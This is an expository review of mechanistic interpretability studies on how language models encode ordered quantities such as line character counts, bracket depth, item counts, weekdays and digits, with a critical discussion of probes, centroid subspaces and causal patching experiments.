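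A narrow peak contains all these waves in nearly equal amounts. The similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is therefore close to

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This is 1 at θ = 0 and falls to 0 at 72 degrees, which is 30 places along the circle. It drops to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, returns to 0 at 144 degrees, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. In 150 dimensions, the faster waves would cancel these swings. The curve ripples for the same reason, since the waves that go round twice make it wobble as it goes round once.

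In return, the model gets better resolution. If 150 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. On a six-dimensional curve that stays at the same distance from the centre and has equal shares of the waves that go round once, twice and three times, neighbours are 0.09 apart.

The ripples also appear without this particular construction. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same stripes. We should therefore expect ringing whenever many ordered values share a few dimensions, and finding it is little evidence about whether the model uses them.

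Waves of fixed length describe the real curve imperfectly, partly because the features' ranges widen at higher counts. The waves explain up to 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

### How attention heads build and read the count

An attention head takes the dot product of a vector computed from the current token, called the query, with vectors computed from earlier tokens, called keys, and copies information from the tokens whose keys give the largest dot products. Haiku represents the line width at newline tokens, on a curve much like the one for the character count. If both quantities lay along straight lines, the dot product of count i and width k would be proportional to i × k, which does not peak at i = k. If they lay on a circle, at angles iφ and kφ, the dot product would be cos((k − i)φ), which does. Rotating one of the curves moves the peak, so the head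 can respond when the count is a few characters short of the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the character count with the line width. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key transformations, the similarity was close to 1 where the count was slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure. Several heads with different offsets combine to estimate how many characters remain. This is evidence that the model uses these representations, and it doesn't rely on deleting anything. Comparing centroids instead of probe vectors would be more direct, because the head operates on activations, not on the probe's weights.

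The heads that build the count are also relevant to the confound between characters and tokens raised in the first section. In layer 0, several heads estimate how many tokens have passed since the newline and multiply by the average token length, about 4 characters. They then correct for whether the tokens they attend to are longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The representation starts from something like a token count but also reflects the actual token lengths. These results don't show how much of the token count is left in the six dimensions at layer 2, but comparing lines with equal numbers of tokens and different lengths could.

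### Deleting the count and substituting another

In the first causal test, Gurnee and colleagues set the coordinates along the leading k principal directions of the centroids to zero at a single early layer. For comparison, they did the same with k random directions. They measured the effect on the model's loss separately for positions where the next token was a newline and for all other positions. Removing the count directions had a large effect only when the next token was a newline.

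This split is more informative than the random baseline, which is a weak control in a wide residual stream. The loss would also have risen before ordinary words if the deletion had damaged the activations in general, or if features that matter for ordinary words shared these directions.

Gurnee and colleagues caution that a subspace need not be dedicated to one feature. They think sharing is less likely here because the character-count subspace is active at most tokens. Features can share directions safely only if they are rarely active together. That argument and the split by token type support each other, but neither rules out that the subspace also represents another feature that matters for newlines, such as the line width.

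The second test changes the count instead of removing it. Let μ(original) be the centroid for the true count and μ(c) the centroid for some other count c. The patched activation is

a − μ(original) + μ(c)

Restricted to the subspace with basis U, this becomes a + UUᵀ(μ(c) − μ(original)).

Substitution differs from the subspace patching described in the first section, which copies the coordinates of another input's activation. Suppose an activation has a coordinate of 7, the centroid for its true count has 6, and the centroid for the new count has 2. Substitution gives 3, which keeps the activation's deviation of 1 from its centroid. Copying a coordinate from another input would replace that deviation with the other input's. If the deviation contains information about another feature, substitution preserves it, which makes the test less vulnerable to shared directions.

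Gurnee and colleagues applied this to the "aluminum" prompt for a range of values of c. They made the change at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", in three neighbouring early layers. They set the count at "also" 6 characters below the count at "called" to keep the two consistent. With a width of 50, "aluminum" fits only if the count is 41 or less, so lowering the count should make the model continue the line. They tried both the full difference between centroids and only its six-dimensional part, and found that the six-dimensional part was enough to change where the model breaks the line.

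Together with the ablation, this is good evidence that the subspace is faithful. The substitution tests a specific prediction about behaviour, and the comparison with the full centroids shows that the remaining 5% of their variance isn't needed to change the break. But this was tested on only one prompt, and the intervention covered three layers at once.

### Probing for the wrong quantity

Gurnee and colleagues report that they first tried to understand line breaking by probing and patching alone, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained their probes on quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current token's position and the line width. They also hadn't expected the model to represent the line width only at newlines, and they had started with one-dimensional regressions.

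The centroid method has the same weakness, since it returns a subspace for any label. Given a label that combines count and width, it would average activations from different parts of the count curve in mixed-width text. The resulting subspace could be reliable and still not describe any quantity the model computes. Dictionary features helped because the researchers didn't have to choose a label in advance. But they saw dozens of features that were vaguely about newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text of known widths.

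A label that is usually accurate can still fail in unfamiliar text. Some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous newline, also attend to the string "@@". In records of changes to source code, this string marks a place where it might make sense to start a new count. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, and this disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. They inserted 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and many of the disruptive ones were associated with code. "Characters since the last newline" may therefore be a poor description of what these heads count in code.

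### The curve in open-weight models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders can't easily repeat the exact study. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports the same measurements in seven open-weight models, on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. In every model except GPT-2, the three leading components of the centroids accounted for 94–98% of the variance, so the curve needs even fewer dimensions in these models than in Haiku.

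| Model | Best layer | R² of linear probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Larger models don't always break lines better. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of the newlines correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the training data explains the difference. In Llama and Gemma-2, dictionary features again peaked at different counts across almost the whole range. But every line had the same width, so this dataset can't separate the number of characters used from the number remaining.

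*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) finds similar geometry in a related task, where Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reads several random strings of equal length. Three attention heads at layer 18 compare the current position with the length of an earlier string. Their keys and queries lie on similar curves that line up where position and length match, and the similarities show ringing. Replacing the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings made the model predict that the next string would end sooner. This intervention replaced whole activations, so it shows where the length is stored but doesn't isolate a subspace.

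### A helix that does not continue

Once a curve looks like a helix, it is tempting to write down a formula for it. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B, placing count v at the point

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T)

Two of the helix's coordinates go round a circle once every T characters, and the third rises steadily. The first two principal components of the centroids for counts 1 to 150 give an estimate of about 155 for T. The helix was then rotated to fit the activations at layer 5 and scored by how much of their variance it explained. Because the score was computed on individual tokens, both scatter around the centroids and errors in the helix's shape lower it.

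R² was 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150, but 0.18 for counts from 20 to 300. Todd and colleagues attribute the drop to the activations not making a second turn in these three dimensions. A helix with a period of 155 would put the count of 175 directly above the count of 20, but the activations don't follow that path.

The first fit could not have revealed this, because the range from 20 to 150 covers only 84% of one turn, and many curves that bend most of the way round would fit about as well. The period of 155 may also not be a property of the model. T-Tech obtained periods of 154.7 for Llama, 154.2 for Qwen and 155.1 for Gemma-2, all close to the 150 characters at which the researchers had wrapped the text. The principal components of a smooth curve tend to be waves whose length depends on how much of the curve the data cover, so the period may just reflect the choice of 150. Or the models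 may stretch the curve to fit the width of the document. Wrapping the same documents at 100 and at 250 characters and estimating T again would show whether the period changes with the width. One could then separate the two explanations by estimating T from the first 100 characters of lines wrapped at 250.

A formula fitted to counts up to 150 therefore only summarizes those counts and shouldn't be used to predict where the model places longer ones. The same applies to Haiku, where the six dimensions and the ten features also come from lines of at most 150 characters. A test of extrapolation would estimate the curve from counts up to 100, say, and predict the centroids for counts from 101 to 150. Leaving out every tenth count and predicting its centroid would be too easy, because the neighbouring centroids nearly determine the answer.

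The formula's failure beyond 150 doesn't by itself discredit the centroid subspace. In Llama, deleting the three leading principal directions of the centroids raised the average error in line-break position from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Setting the coordinates to their mean instead of zero gave very similar results, so the damage doesn't come from the choice of offset. The damage grew at larger widths, but this doesn't prove that the model uses the same directions for counts above 150, because a line of 250 characters first passes through all the lower counts, where the model can wrongly break it.

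The directions used for the helix were the weights of three linear probes trained to predict the cosine, the sine and the count. Deleting these directions had little effect at widths up to 150, probably because deleting probe directions can leave the centroids well apart, as in the two-value example of the previous section.

Todd and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights, using only widths up to 150, to move the activations towards the ideal helix in the probes' coordinates. The average error over widths up to 300 fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. When they trained the added weights only to make the count probe return the true count, without the helix, the error fell to 7.9, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the helix. The trained model also did better at most widths above 150, although the helix explained only 34% of the variance over counts from 20 to 300.

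## Nesting depth and item counts in open-weight models

Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines well, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line, so character count was a favourable case for finding a subspace that the model uses. For other ordered quantities, the centroids can look just as orderly even when the model answers wrongly or doesn't need the quantity. In models with public weights, researchers have found many counts that a probe can decode, but much less evidence that the models use them.

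### Five ordered labels in three models

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Saksham Bassi and Sharvi Tomar looked for curves like Haiku's in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They labelled tokens by bracket depth (the number of brackets still open), indentation level in Python code, row and column in a synthetic table, and order of magnitude for numbers in web text. Half of the bracket sequences were synthetic, and the rest came from source code.

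For each layer and label, they computed one centroid per value and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the centroids' variance. They also trained probes on 4,000 activations and tested them on another 1,000. Finally, they replaced an activation's coordinates along the top three principal directions with those of a token with a different value, and measured how far the probe's score fell.

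| Label | Values | Components for 90% | Best probe score on held-out data | Drop, top three directions | Drop, three random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% | 26–42 points | under 1 point |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% | 65–83 points | under 1 point |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% | 49–67 points | under 1 point |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% | 58–69 points | about 1 point or less |
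| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | R² falls by 8–22 | R² falls by up to 3.1 |

These patches don't test whether the models use the subspaces, because the score is based on the probe's output. Any working probe has to respond to the differences between the centroids, so replacing them with the differences for another value should make it fail whether or not a later layer uses the same directions. The random control is also weak, as in any wide residual stream (Gemma-2-2B's has 2,304 dimensions). Bassi and Tomar acknowledge that their test shows where the information is concentrated but not whether it affects the model's output.

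### Bracket depth and one outlying centroid

Bracket depth has the simplest geometry in the table but the weakest classifier. The probes scored at least 99% on their training data, but we can learn very little from this because, as Thomas Cover showed in 1965, a linear classifier in d dimensions can usually fit even random two-way labels on up to about 2d examples. For Gemma-2-2B that limit is 4,608, above the 4,000 training examples, and the other two models are wider, so their limits are higher.

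The held-out scores of 53–57% are well above Bassi and Tomar's chance level of 9%, or one in eleven, but that level assumes that all depths are equally common. *Refit the Probe* (2026) measured bracket depth in real Python, where most nesting is shallow. It found that probes scored 85.9% in Pythia-160M and 81.6% in Mamba-130M at the input layer, where an activation depends only on the current token. A probe at a later layer has to beat the input-layer score to show that a model tracks depth.

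Bassi and Tomar attribute the gap between training and test scores to a correlation between depth and token identity. They also argue that the embedding already places each bracket at the right point on the curve. The embedding can't do this in general, because the same opening bracket can bring the depth to 1 or to 9. The token does show whether a bracket opens or closes. In a synthetic string, only a closing bracket can bring the depth to 0, and in real code, depth 0 includes any text outside all brackets, so the tokens at depth 0 differ in kind from the rest.

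The centroids fit this explanation. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the centroid for depth 0 has a direction of its own, while those for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction. One outlying centroid can put most of the variance on a single component. Suppose ten centroids are scattered around a common centre at a typical (root-mean-square) distance r, and the eleventh is at a distance D from that centre, at right angles to the scatter. After we subtract the mean, the squared spread is (10/11)D² along the line to the outlier and 10r² in all other directions together. The share of the first component is therefore

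D² / (D² + 11r²)

which is 90% when D is ten times r. The other ten centroids could be in any order and fill nine dimensions, and the method would still report a rank of one.

The near-coincidence of depths 2 to 10 may be misleading because it is based on cosines between the average activations. If these averages share a large common component, their cosines will be close to 1 even when the differences between them are perfectly ordered. It would be more informative to drop depth 0, repeat the PCA on the remaining centroids, and check whether centroids from new data fall in the same order.

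Sparse autoencoder features suggest that the representation of depth has some order. One feature's activation rises steadily with depth, and another's peaks at the greatest depth. A third feature is active at depth 0, but it also ranks among the top 20 features for several other labels, mostly as a detector of the value 0. Bassi and Tomar describe such features as marking the beginning of a structure, so the outlying direction may have little to do with brackets specifically.

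An outlier at depth 0 would also distort their analysis of attention heads. They measured how much each head's query weights change the pattern of distances between centroids, and took the small changes for brackets as a sign that the curve needs no further processing. Ten of the 55 distances involve depth 0. If those ten are much longer than the others, they dominate the correlation, and a head could rearrange the other depths without changing it much.

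In Qwen3-4B, the share of variance explained by the first component jumps to nearly 100% in the middle layers for both indentation and table rows. The first token of each text may be the cause. In many language models, its activation vector has a much larger norm than any other token's. Gemma's tokenizer puts a special marker in that position, but Qwen's does not, so in Qwen the extreme activation could belong to a token labelled as row 0 or indentation 0. Recomputing the centroids without the first token of each text would test this.

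### When the next bracket depends on depth

Whether a model needs the depth depends on what it has to predict. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* used strings with at least 20 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the last one opened, and the number of open brackets doesn't help. On the harder versions of the task, removing the depth subspace had no effect, although a probe's estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random earlier token cut it by 1.4.

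However, when the researchers intervened on the attention head's queries and keys instead, they found that the depth directions help the head find the matching bracket. An ablation in the residual stream can miss this effect if the head has enough other information to find the same token.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) reports the opposite result for languages where counting is the whole task. With one type of bracket, for example, a closing bracket is allowed whenever at least one is open. When Singh intervened on the main direction from a probe for stack depth, the model's predictions collapsed almost completely. We should expect the two studies to differ, because Singh's task requires tracking depth, which is nearly useless for the task in the other study.

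For strings with several bracket types, a better candidate is a subspace for the open brackets. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) models the activation as a sum that includes two vectors for each open bracket, one for its position in the stack and one for its type at that position. Removing the resulting 24-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on closing brackets in strings held out from the fit. Random subspaces of the same rank served as controls. The representation may rotate from one layer to the next, so ablating a basis fitted at one layer could miss part of the feature at the next. A broader version of the subspace therefore combines fits from neighbouring layers.

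### Reading and editing the count of identical items

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of repeated items and asked how many items each string contained. Most models answered correctly up to some length and then failed abruptly, at a median of 50 items. Dai and Fan then examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, having them answer without writing out any reasoning first.

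A linear regression was fitted to predict the count from the activation at the last token of the prompt. A regression with thousands of input dimensions and only a few dozen counts can fit any labels, so each one was tested on held-out counts. R² was between 0.94 and 0.999 at all four depths examined in every model. Predictions rounded to a whole number were most often exact in early layers.

They then moved the final token's activation along the regression's direction to the values for other counts. This almost never changed the answer, although some edits were large. In one model, a shift of twenty counts at the last layer moved the activation by 57% of the distance between real activations for the two counts. Copying the whole last-layer activation from a prompt with a different count made each model produce the start of that prompt's answer in all 20 of its trials.

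The regression direction accounts for only 3–9% of the squared difference between two such activations. Dai and Fan got a much better subspace from centroids, which they computed by averaging the activations for each count over several symbols and delimiters. Patching the top 8 to 32 principal directions of the centroids, depending on the model, was enough to reproduce 90% of the effect of patching the full activation. Random directions within the span of the centroids reached 90% only when they covered nearly the whole span.

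This subspace probably holds mostly the model's answer rather than the count. The averages came only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so every activation labelled 37 came from a prompt where the model answered 37, and more data of this kind can't separate the two. Dai and Fan's other tests suggest that the subspace holds the answer. In five of the six models, patching the directions of the output weights for number tokens transferred the result. The same patch worked equally well when the model only had to copy a number from the prompt or look one up in a list. Including prompts with wrong answers, and comparing different counts that led to the same answer, would separate the count from the number the model is about to write.

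### Shifting the count where it builds up

The model has to compute the count from the items, so Dai and Fan also edited the activations at the items. They ran the model on one long list and recorded the activation at each item, which traced a path through activation space as the running count rose. They used the leading directions of this path as the count subspace. In shorter lists, at every item from a chosen point onwards, they replaced the component for count i with the component for count i + δ, with δ between −8 and 8.

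At middle layers, this moved the answer in three of the six models, by 0.20 to 0.52 for each item of shift. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, the slope at layer 11 was 0.43, so a shift of five items changes the answer by about two. Equally large shifts in a random direction generally had little effect or moved the answer the other way. The exception was layer 17 of the same model, where the random slope was 0.20, against 0.34 for the count subspace. The results depended heavily on where the researchers intervened:

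| Position | Layer | Edit | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | Four depths | Regression direction | Almost none |
| Last token of the prompt | Last | Whole activation | Start of the other prompt's answer in 20 of 20 trials |
| Items | About a quarter of the way through | Count subspace | None |
| Items | Middle | Count subspace | 0.20–0.52 per item in three models, at most 0.08 in the others |
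| Items | After the answer has formed | Count subspace | None |
| Last 8 or 12 items | From layer 5 or 8 upwards | Whole activations | Other list's count carried forward in 26 of 51 cases, in three models |

An edit at an item can affect the answer only through attention heads in later layers. If the edit is made too early, the following layers can recompute the count from the unchanged tokens. An edit made after the heads have copied information from the item is too late to change the answer. At the last token, an edit to the count may be overwritten if it is made before those heads act.

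A subspace could therefore be faithful at one layer and position and have no effect at another, so the failures in the other three models are weak evidence. Dai and Fan edited four layers of each model, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80, so the edit might have worked at layers between the ones they tried.

The successful edits also have a confound. In a list of identical items, each new item raises both the count and the position in the text by a fixed amount. A subspace built from one such list can't separate count from position, and shifting the position might also change the model's answer.

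Dai and Fan separated item count from total length using mixed lists, where a target item appears among others. The two could be read along nearly perpendicular directions, but the regression fitted on identical items didn't work on the mixed lists, and the models' own accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports a probe that does generalize across positions. In models trained on a state-tracking task, it read a running count at positions 16 to 100 with an R² of at least 0.993. The paper warns that this doesn't identify a unique code for the count. For Dai and Fan's models, the most useful next experiment would be to repeat the shift in mixed lists, changing the count while keeping the length fixed.

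### Transplanting whole activations

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on how the running count passes from one item to the next. Suppose the model reads a list of 20 items, but the activations at the last few items are replaced with activations from a list of 30. After five more items, the model should answer 35 if it continues from the transplanted activations, and 25 if it counts the text again.

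In gpt-oss-20b, Dai and Fan replaced the activations at a list's last eight items, from layer 8 upwards, with those from another list. The model's answer matched the other list's count exactly in 10 of 13 new cases and was within one of it in 12. It matched exactly in 9 of 20 cases for gemma-4-26b, with twelve items replaced, and in 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Writing a list's own activations back into it changed nothing. In gpt-oss-20b, replacing one, two or four items also had no effect, nor did replacing eight items from layer 9 upwards.

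In another control, the transplanted items came from an earlier part of the other list, and the model continued from the lower count at that point rather than from the list's total. This makes it likely that the running count, or something that rises with it, moved with the activations. However, whole activations also contain everything else the model stores at those items, including any position information, so the transplant shows which tokens and layers carry the count forward but doesn't identify a subspace.

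They also applied the procedure to a task without counting, in which gemma-4-26b tracked objects that swap places. After the edit, the answers matched the state from the other history in 28–59% of questions, compared with 13–39% when the model's own activations were written back. The model still output the text of the earlier swap correctly, so the edit changed the tracked state without erasing the record of events. When the model could write out its reasoning before answering, it reread the history and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

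### A readable count and a wrong answer

If a probe can recover the correct count when the model's answer is wrong, the error must arise between the representation and the output. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) studies this in five small Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. When asked how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. In the 1B model, a regression still predicts the count from the last token with an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding.

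Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to late MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each position separately. To see where the answer changed, he applied the model's output weights to intermediate activations. For every list of 8 to 15 items he examined in the 1B model, this gave an answer of 12 just before the MLP at layer 14 and 8 just after it.

The ablations don't fully support the claim that this block overwrites a correct count. Setting the block's output to zero never produced the right answer. With 9 to 11 items the model still answered 8, and with 12 or 15 it answered 16. The regression recovers the count from the activation, but the model may never have converted that count into a number to write.

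The evidence from the 3B model is better. Replacing the output of one late MLP with its average on lists of ten different words gave answers of 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 items. These answers follow the true count fairly closely, but this model answers 11 for ten different words, so part of the shift may come from the replacement. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars also corrected the answer, which suggests the format of the list triggers the error. The regressions used only 13 prompts per model, and the count always rose with the length of the list, as with Dai and Fan's identical items.

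*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B and other models, the directions that encode a count are nearly perpendicular to the output weights for digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. Garcia argues that the output weights therefore can't convert the encoded count into a digit.

However, the count probes used activations averaged over the words being counted, while the output weights are applied to the last token's activation after the final layer. A model need not store a count at the word "cat" in the directions it later uses to write a digit. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of about 0.016 with any output weight, so the small cosines are what we would expect from unrelated directions.

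Garcia's repairs suggest that getting the count to the last token is a large part of the problem. Retraining only the output weights for nine digits raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose a digit, but lowered it from 7.2% to 0% when the model could write freely. Training small additions to the attention weights, which control what moves between tokens, raised free-writing accuracy to 83.1%. These additions have 7.67 million trained parameters, which could also have improved the counting itself, so the result doesn't prove that the model already had a usable count.

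*RepProbe* (2026) tests whether a video language model can count repeated actions. The probe could recover the count from the model's activations, but the model's answers favoured a few numbers. A mismatch in layer or token position can't explain this gap, because the probe was trained on the same final activation from which the model produces its answer. Either the output weights don't use the directions that the probe found, or a preference for certain numbers outweighs them.

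### Counter states that also contain the record

The centroids of activations for each count can form a clean curve even when individual activations don't separate by count. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count short records, each with a city and a score, scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. They grouped the activations at the end of each record by the number of records so far, from 1 to 10, and computed each group's centroid. Three components held about 98% of the variance among these centroids. But assigning new activations to the nearest centroid gave the right count only 46% of the time in Qwen and 40% in Gemma.

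The centroids were also unequally reliable. Every prompt contained a first record, but only 10% contained a tenth, so the first centroid was the mean of 200 activations and the last was the mean of only 20. The last centroid's sampling error was therefore about three times as large.

Moving the activation at the last record along a regression direction for the count didn't control the answer. Gemma's answers stayed the same at every layer. In Qwen, shifts meant to raise the answer changed it seven times, and six of those changes lowered it. Three centroid directions at the answer position, computed from the final counts, had a much clearer effect. In one test, removing them raised the error by 54% of the true count in Qwen and 52% in Gemma, compared with removing other directions. Shan and colleagues matched those other directions in both rank and the size of the change, which made them a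 stronger control than a random subspace. At the answer position, though, the count again coincides with the number the model is about to write.

When the models reason in writing, they list the records one by one before giving a total, and the total then depends mainly on that list instead of the records in the original passage. Once the list was finished, blanking the records in the passage left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while blanking the list cut it to 1% and 15%. A subspace estimated at the records in the passage would therefore be at the wrong token positions for this final step, even if it encoded the count well.

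Shan and colleagues tested whether the models keep a running count while listing. They used lists without numbers and copied the activations from one item over those of the item before it. If the model is counting, replacing the fourth item's activations with the fifth's should make it skip the fifth record and list the sixth. Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers wrote the item's own activations back instead, Qwen skipped ahead in none of the trials and Gemma in two.

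But the copied activations cover the whole item, including the city's name. A model would behave the same way without counting if it found the last city it listed and continued with the next record in the passage. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the transferred states carry both the count and the content of the record. Copying the fifth item from a list about a different passage would separate the two, because its city wouldn't appear in the current passage. A model that relied on the count should still continue with the sixth record, while one that relied on the city would have no record to continue from.

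## Days of the week and digits: fitting circles and helices

The centroid method leaves the position of each value free, so the data determine the shape. Researchers who expect a particular shape can instead fix it first, for example by placing the seven days evenly around a circle, and then look for the directions in which the activations match it best. This approach needs less data and can predict positions for values missing from the data, but a good match is weaker evidence for the shape than it seems.

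### Circles among dictionary features

Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays without assuming them in advance. They started from the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They argued that if a feature fills a plane, an autoencoder with a penalty on active features will cover the plane with many similar directions instead of two. So they grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components of the result.

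In GPT-2, separate groups of directions placed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century in order around circles. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The circle was usually in the second and third components, because the first measured the feature's intensity. The radius grew with intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

To rank the groups automatically, they relaxed their definition of an irreducible, or "true", multi-dimensional feature into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the plane's two coordinates across all rotations, so it is zero if some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of activations that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. GPT-2's weekday group had a separability index of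 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. On the two scores combined, the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

The softening matters for weekdays because the strict definition would count the weekday feature as reducible. A line through two of the seven isolated points contains every activation for those two days. Even seven equally common points spaced evenly around a circle would have a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29.

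### The circular probe

If the shape is a circle with period T, the value n belongs at the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

A circular probe is a pair of linear regressions that predict these two coordinates from an activation. To decode the prediction, we take its angle θ, compute θT/2π, and round to the nearest whole number, counting T as 0.

With T = 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and the digit 7 belongs at 252 degrees, or (−0.31, −0.95). Suppose the probe returns (−0.40, −0.70). The angle is about 240 degrees, and 240/36 is 6.7, which rounds to 7. The point is 0.81 from the centre instead of 1, but this doesn't affect the answer. Angular errors below 18 degrees don't affect it either. An angle of 355 degrees gives 9.9, which rounds to 10, so the digit is 0.

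*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trains a circular probe on the difference between the decoded number and the true digit. Unless such a loss wraps around at 10, it treats a decoded 9.9 as a large error when the true digit is 0, even though the angle is nearly right.

An accurate circular probe doesn't prove that the activations form a circle. Suppose a model represents the ten digits as orthogonal vectors of equal length. A linear map can send each vector to its digit's point on a circle, so the probe would be perfectly accurate. But the digit centroids would vary along nine dimensions, and the probe's plane would contain only 2/9, or about 22%, of their variance. Reporting that share alongside the probe's accuracy would distinguish this case from an actual circle.

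When a feature has few values, even finding them in the right order is weak evidence. Engels and colleagues trained their weekday probe on the five leading principal components of the activations. The centroids of the seven days, once centred, span at most six dimensions. If they span all five dimensions available to the probe, a probe for the days in random order would still explain 5/6 of the variance among the centroids on average. The ring that the days form in the two leading principal components in Mistral and Llama 3 8B is better evidence, because PCA doesn't use the labels.

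### Moving a weekday around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't answer the questions, so the researchers intervened in the other two models, at the token for the starting day or month. They moved the activation's point on the circle to another day's position, computed from the label alone, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17, where the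 models copy the day to the last token.

The circle edit also usually had more effect than copying the five leading principal components from the other prompt, although the circle's plane lies within those five. The difference may have little to do with the circle. The circle edit replaces everything outside the plane with its average, which removes any second copy of the old day, while the five-component patch leaves the remaining dimensions unchanged. A fair comparison would average the remaining dimensions in both cases.

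They also moved the point across the whole plane in Mistral's layer 5, varying its distance from the centre as well as its angle. The answer depended mainly on the angle, as the circle hypothesis predicts.

The plane from the dictionary features was slightly less effective than the probe's plane at its own layer, but much more reliable across layers. At layer 8 of Mistral, editing with the probe's plane put the new answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) an average of 2.58 above the old answer's, compared with 2.01 for the dictionary plane. At layer 6, without refitting, the probe's plane left the two logits about equal, while the dictionary plane still put the new answer's logit 2.32 higher. The probe, a regression on 49 prompts, may depend on directions that only cancel noise at one layer.

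### One circle for each digit

Numbers have too many values for a single circle. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, proposed a separate circle for each digit. They noticed that when Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its errors are multiples of 10 or 100. Noise in a single value representing the whole number would produce mostly near misses.

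They trained circular probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit in 91% of the numbers for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%, although it was higher in base 5. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, but Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, so its tokenization doesn't require it to separate those digits.

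A single circle for the whole number worked less than 1% of the time. But its 2,000 points would be only 0.18 degrees apart, so even a model with such a circle would probably fail this test. The success in base 10 shows that the models encode digits, but it doesn't show that each digit lies on a circle, because a code with ten separate directions per digit would also generalize to new numbers.

The causal test is more informative about the shape. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the sign of both circular coordinates for one digit at layer 3. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, so the 7 in 375 becomes a 2 and the model should answer 325. The model gave the intended number in 15% of cases for the hundreds digit, 10% for the tens and 15% for the units. About half of the answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. Intervening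 along a linear direction for the number's value produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

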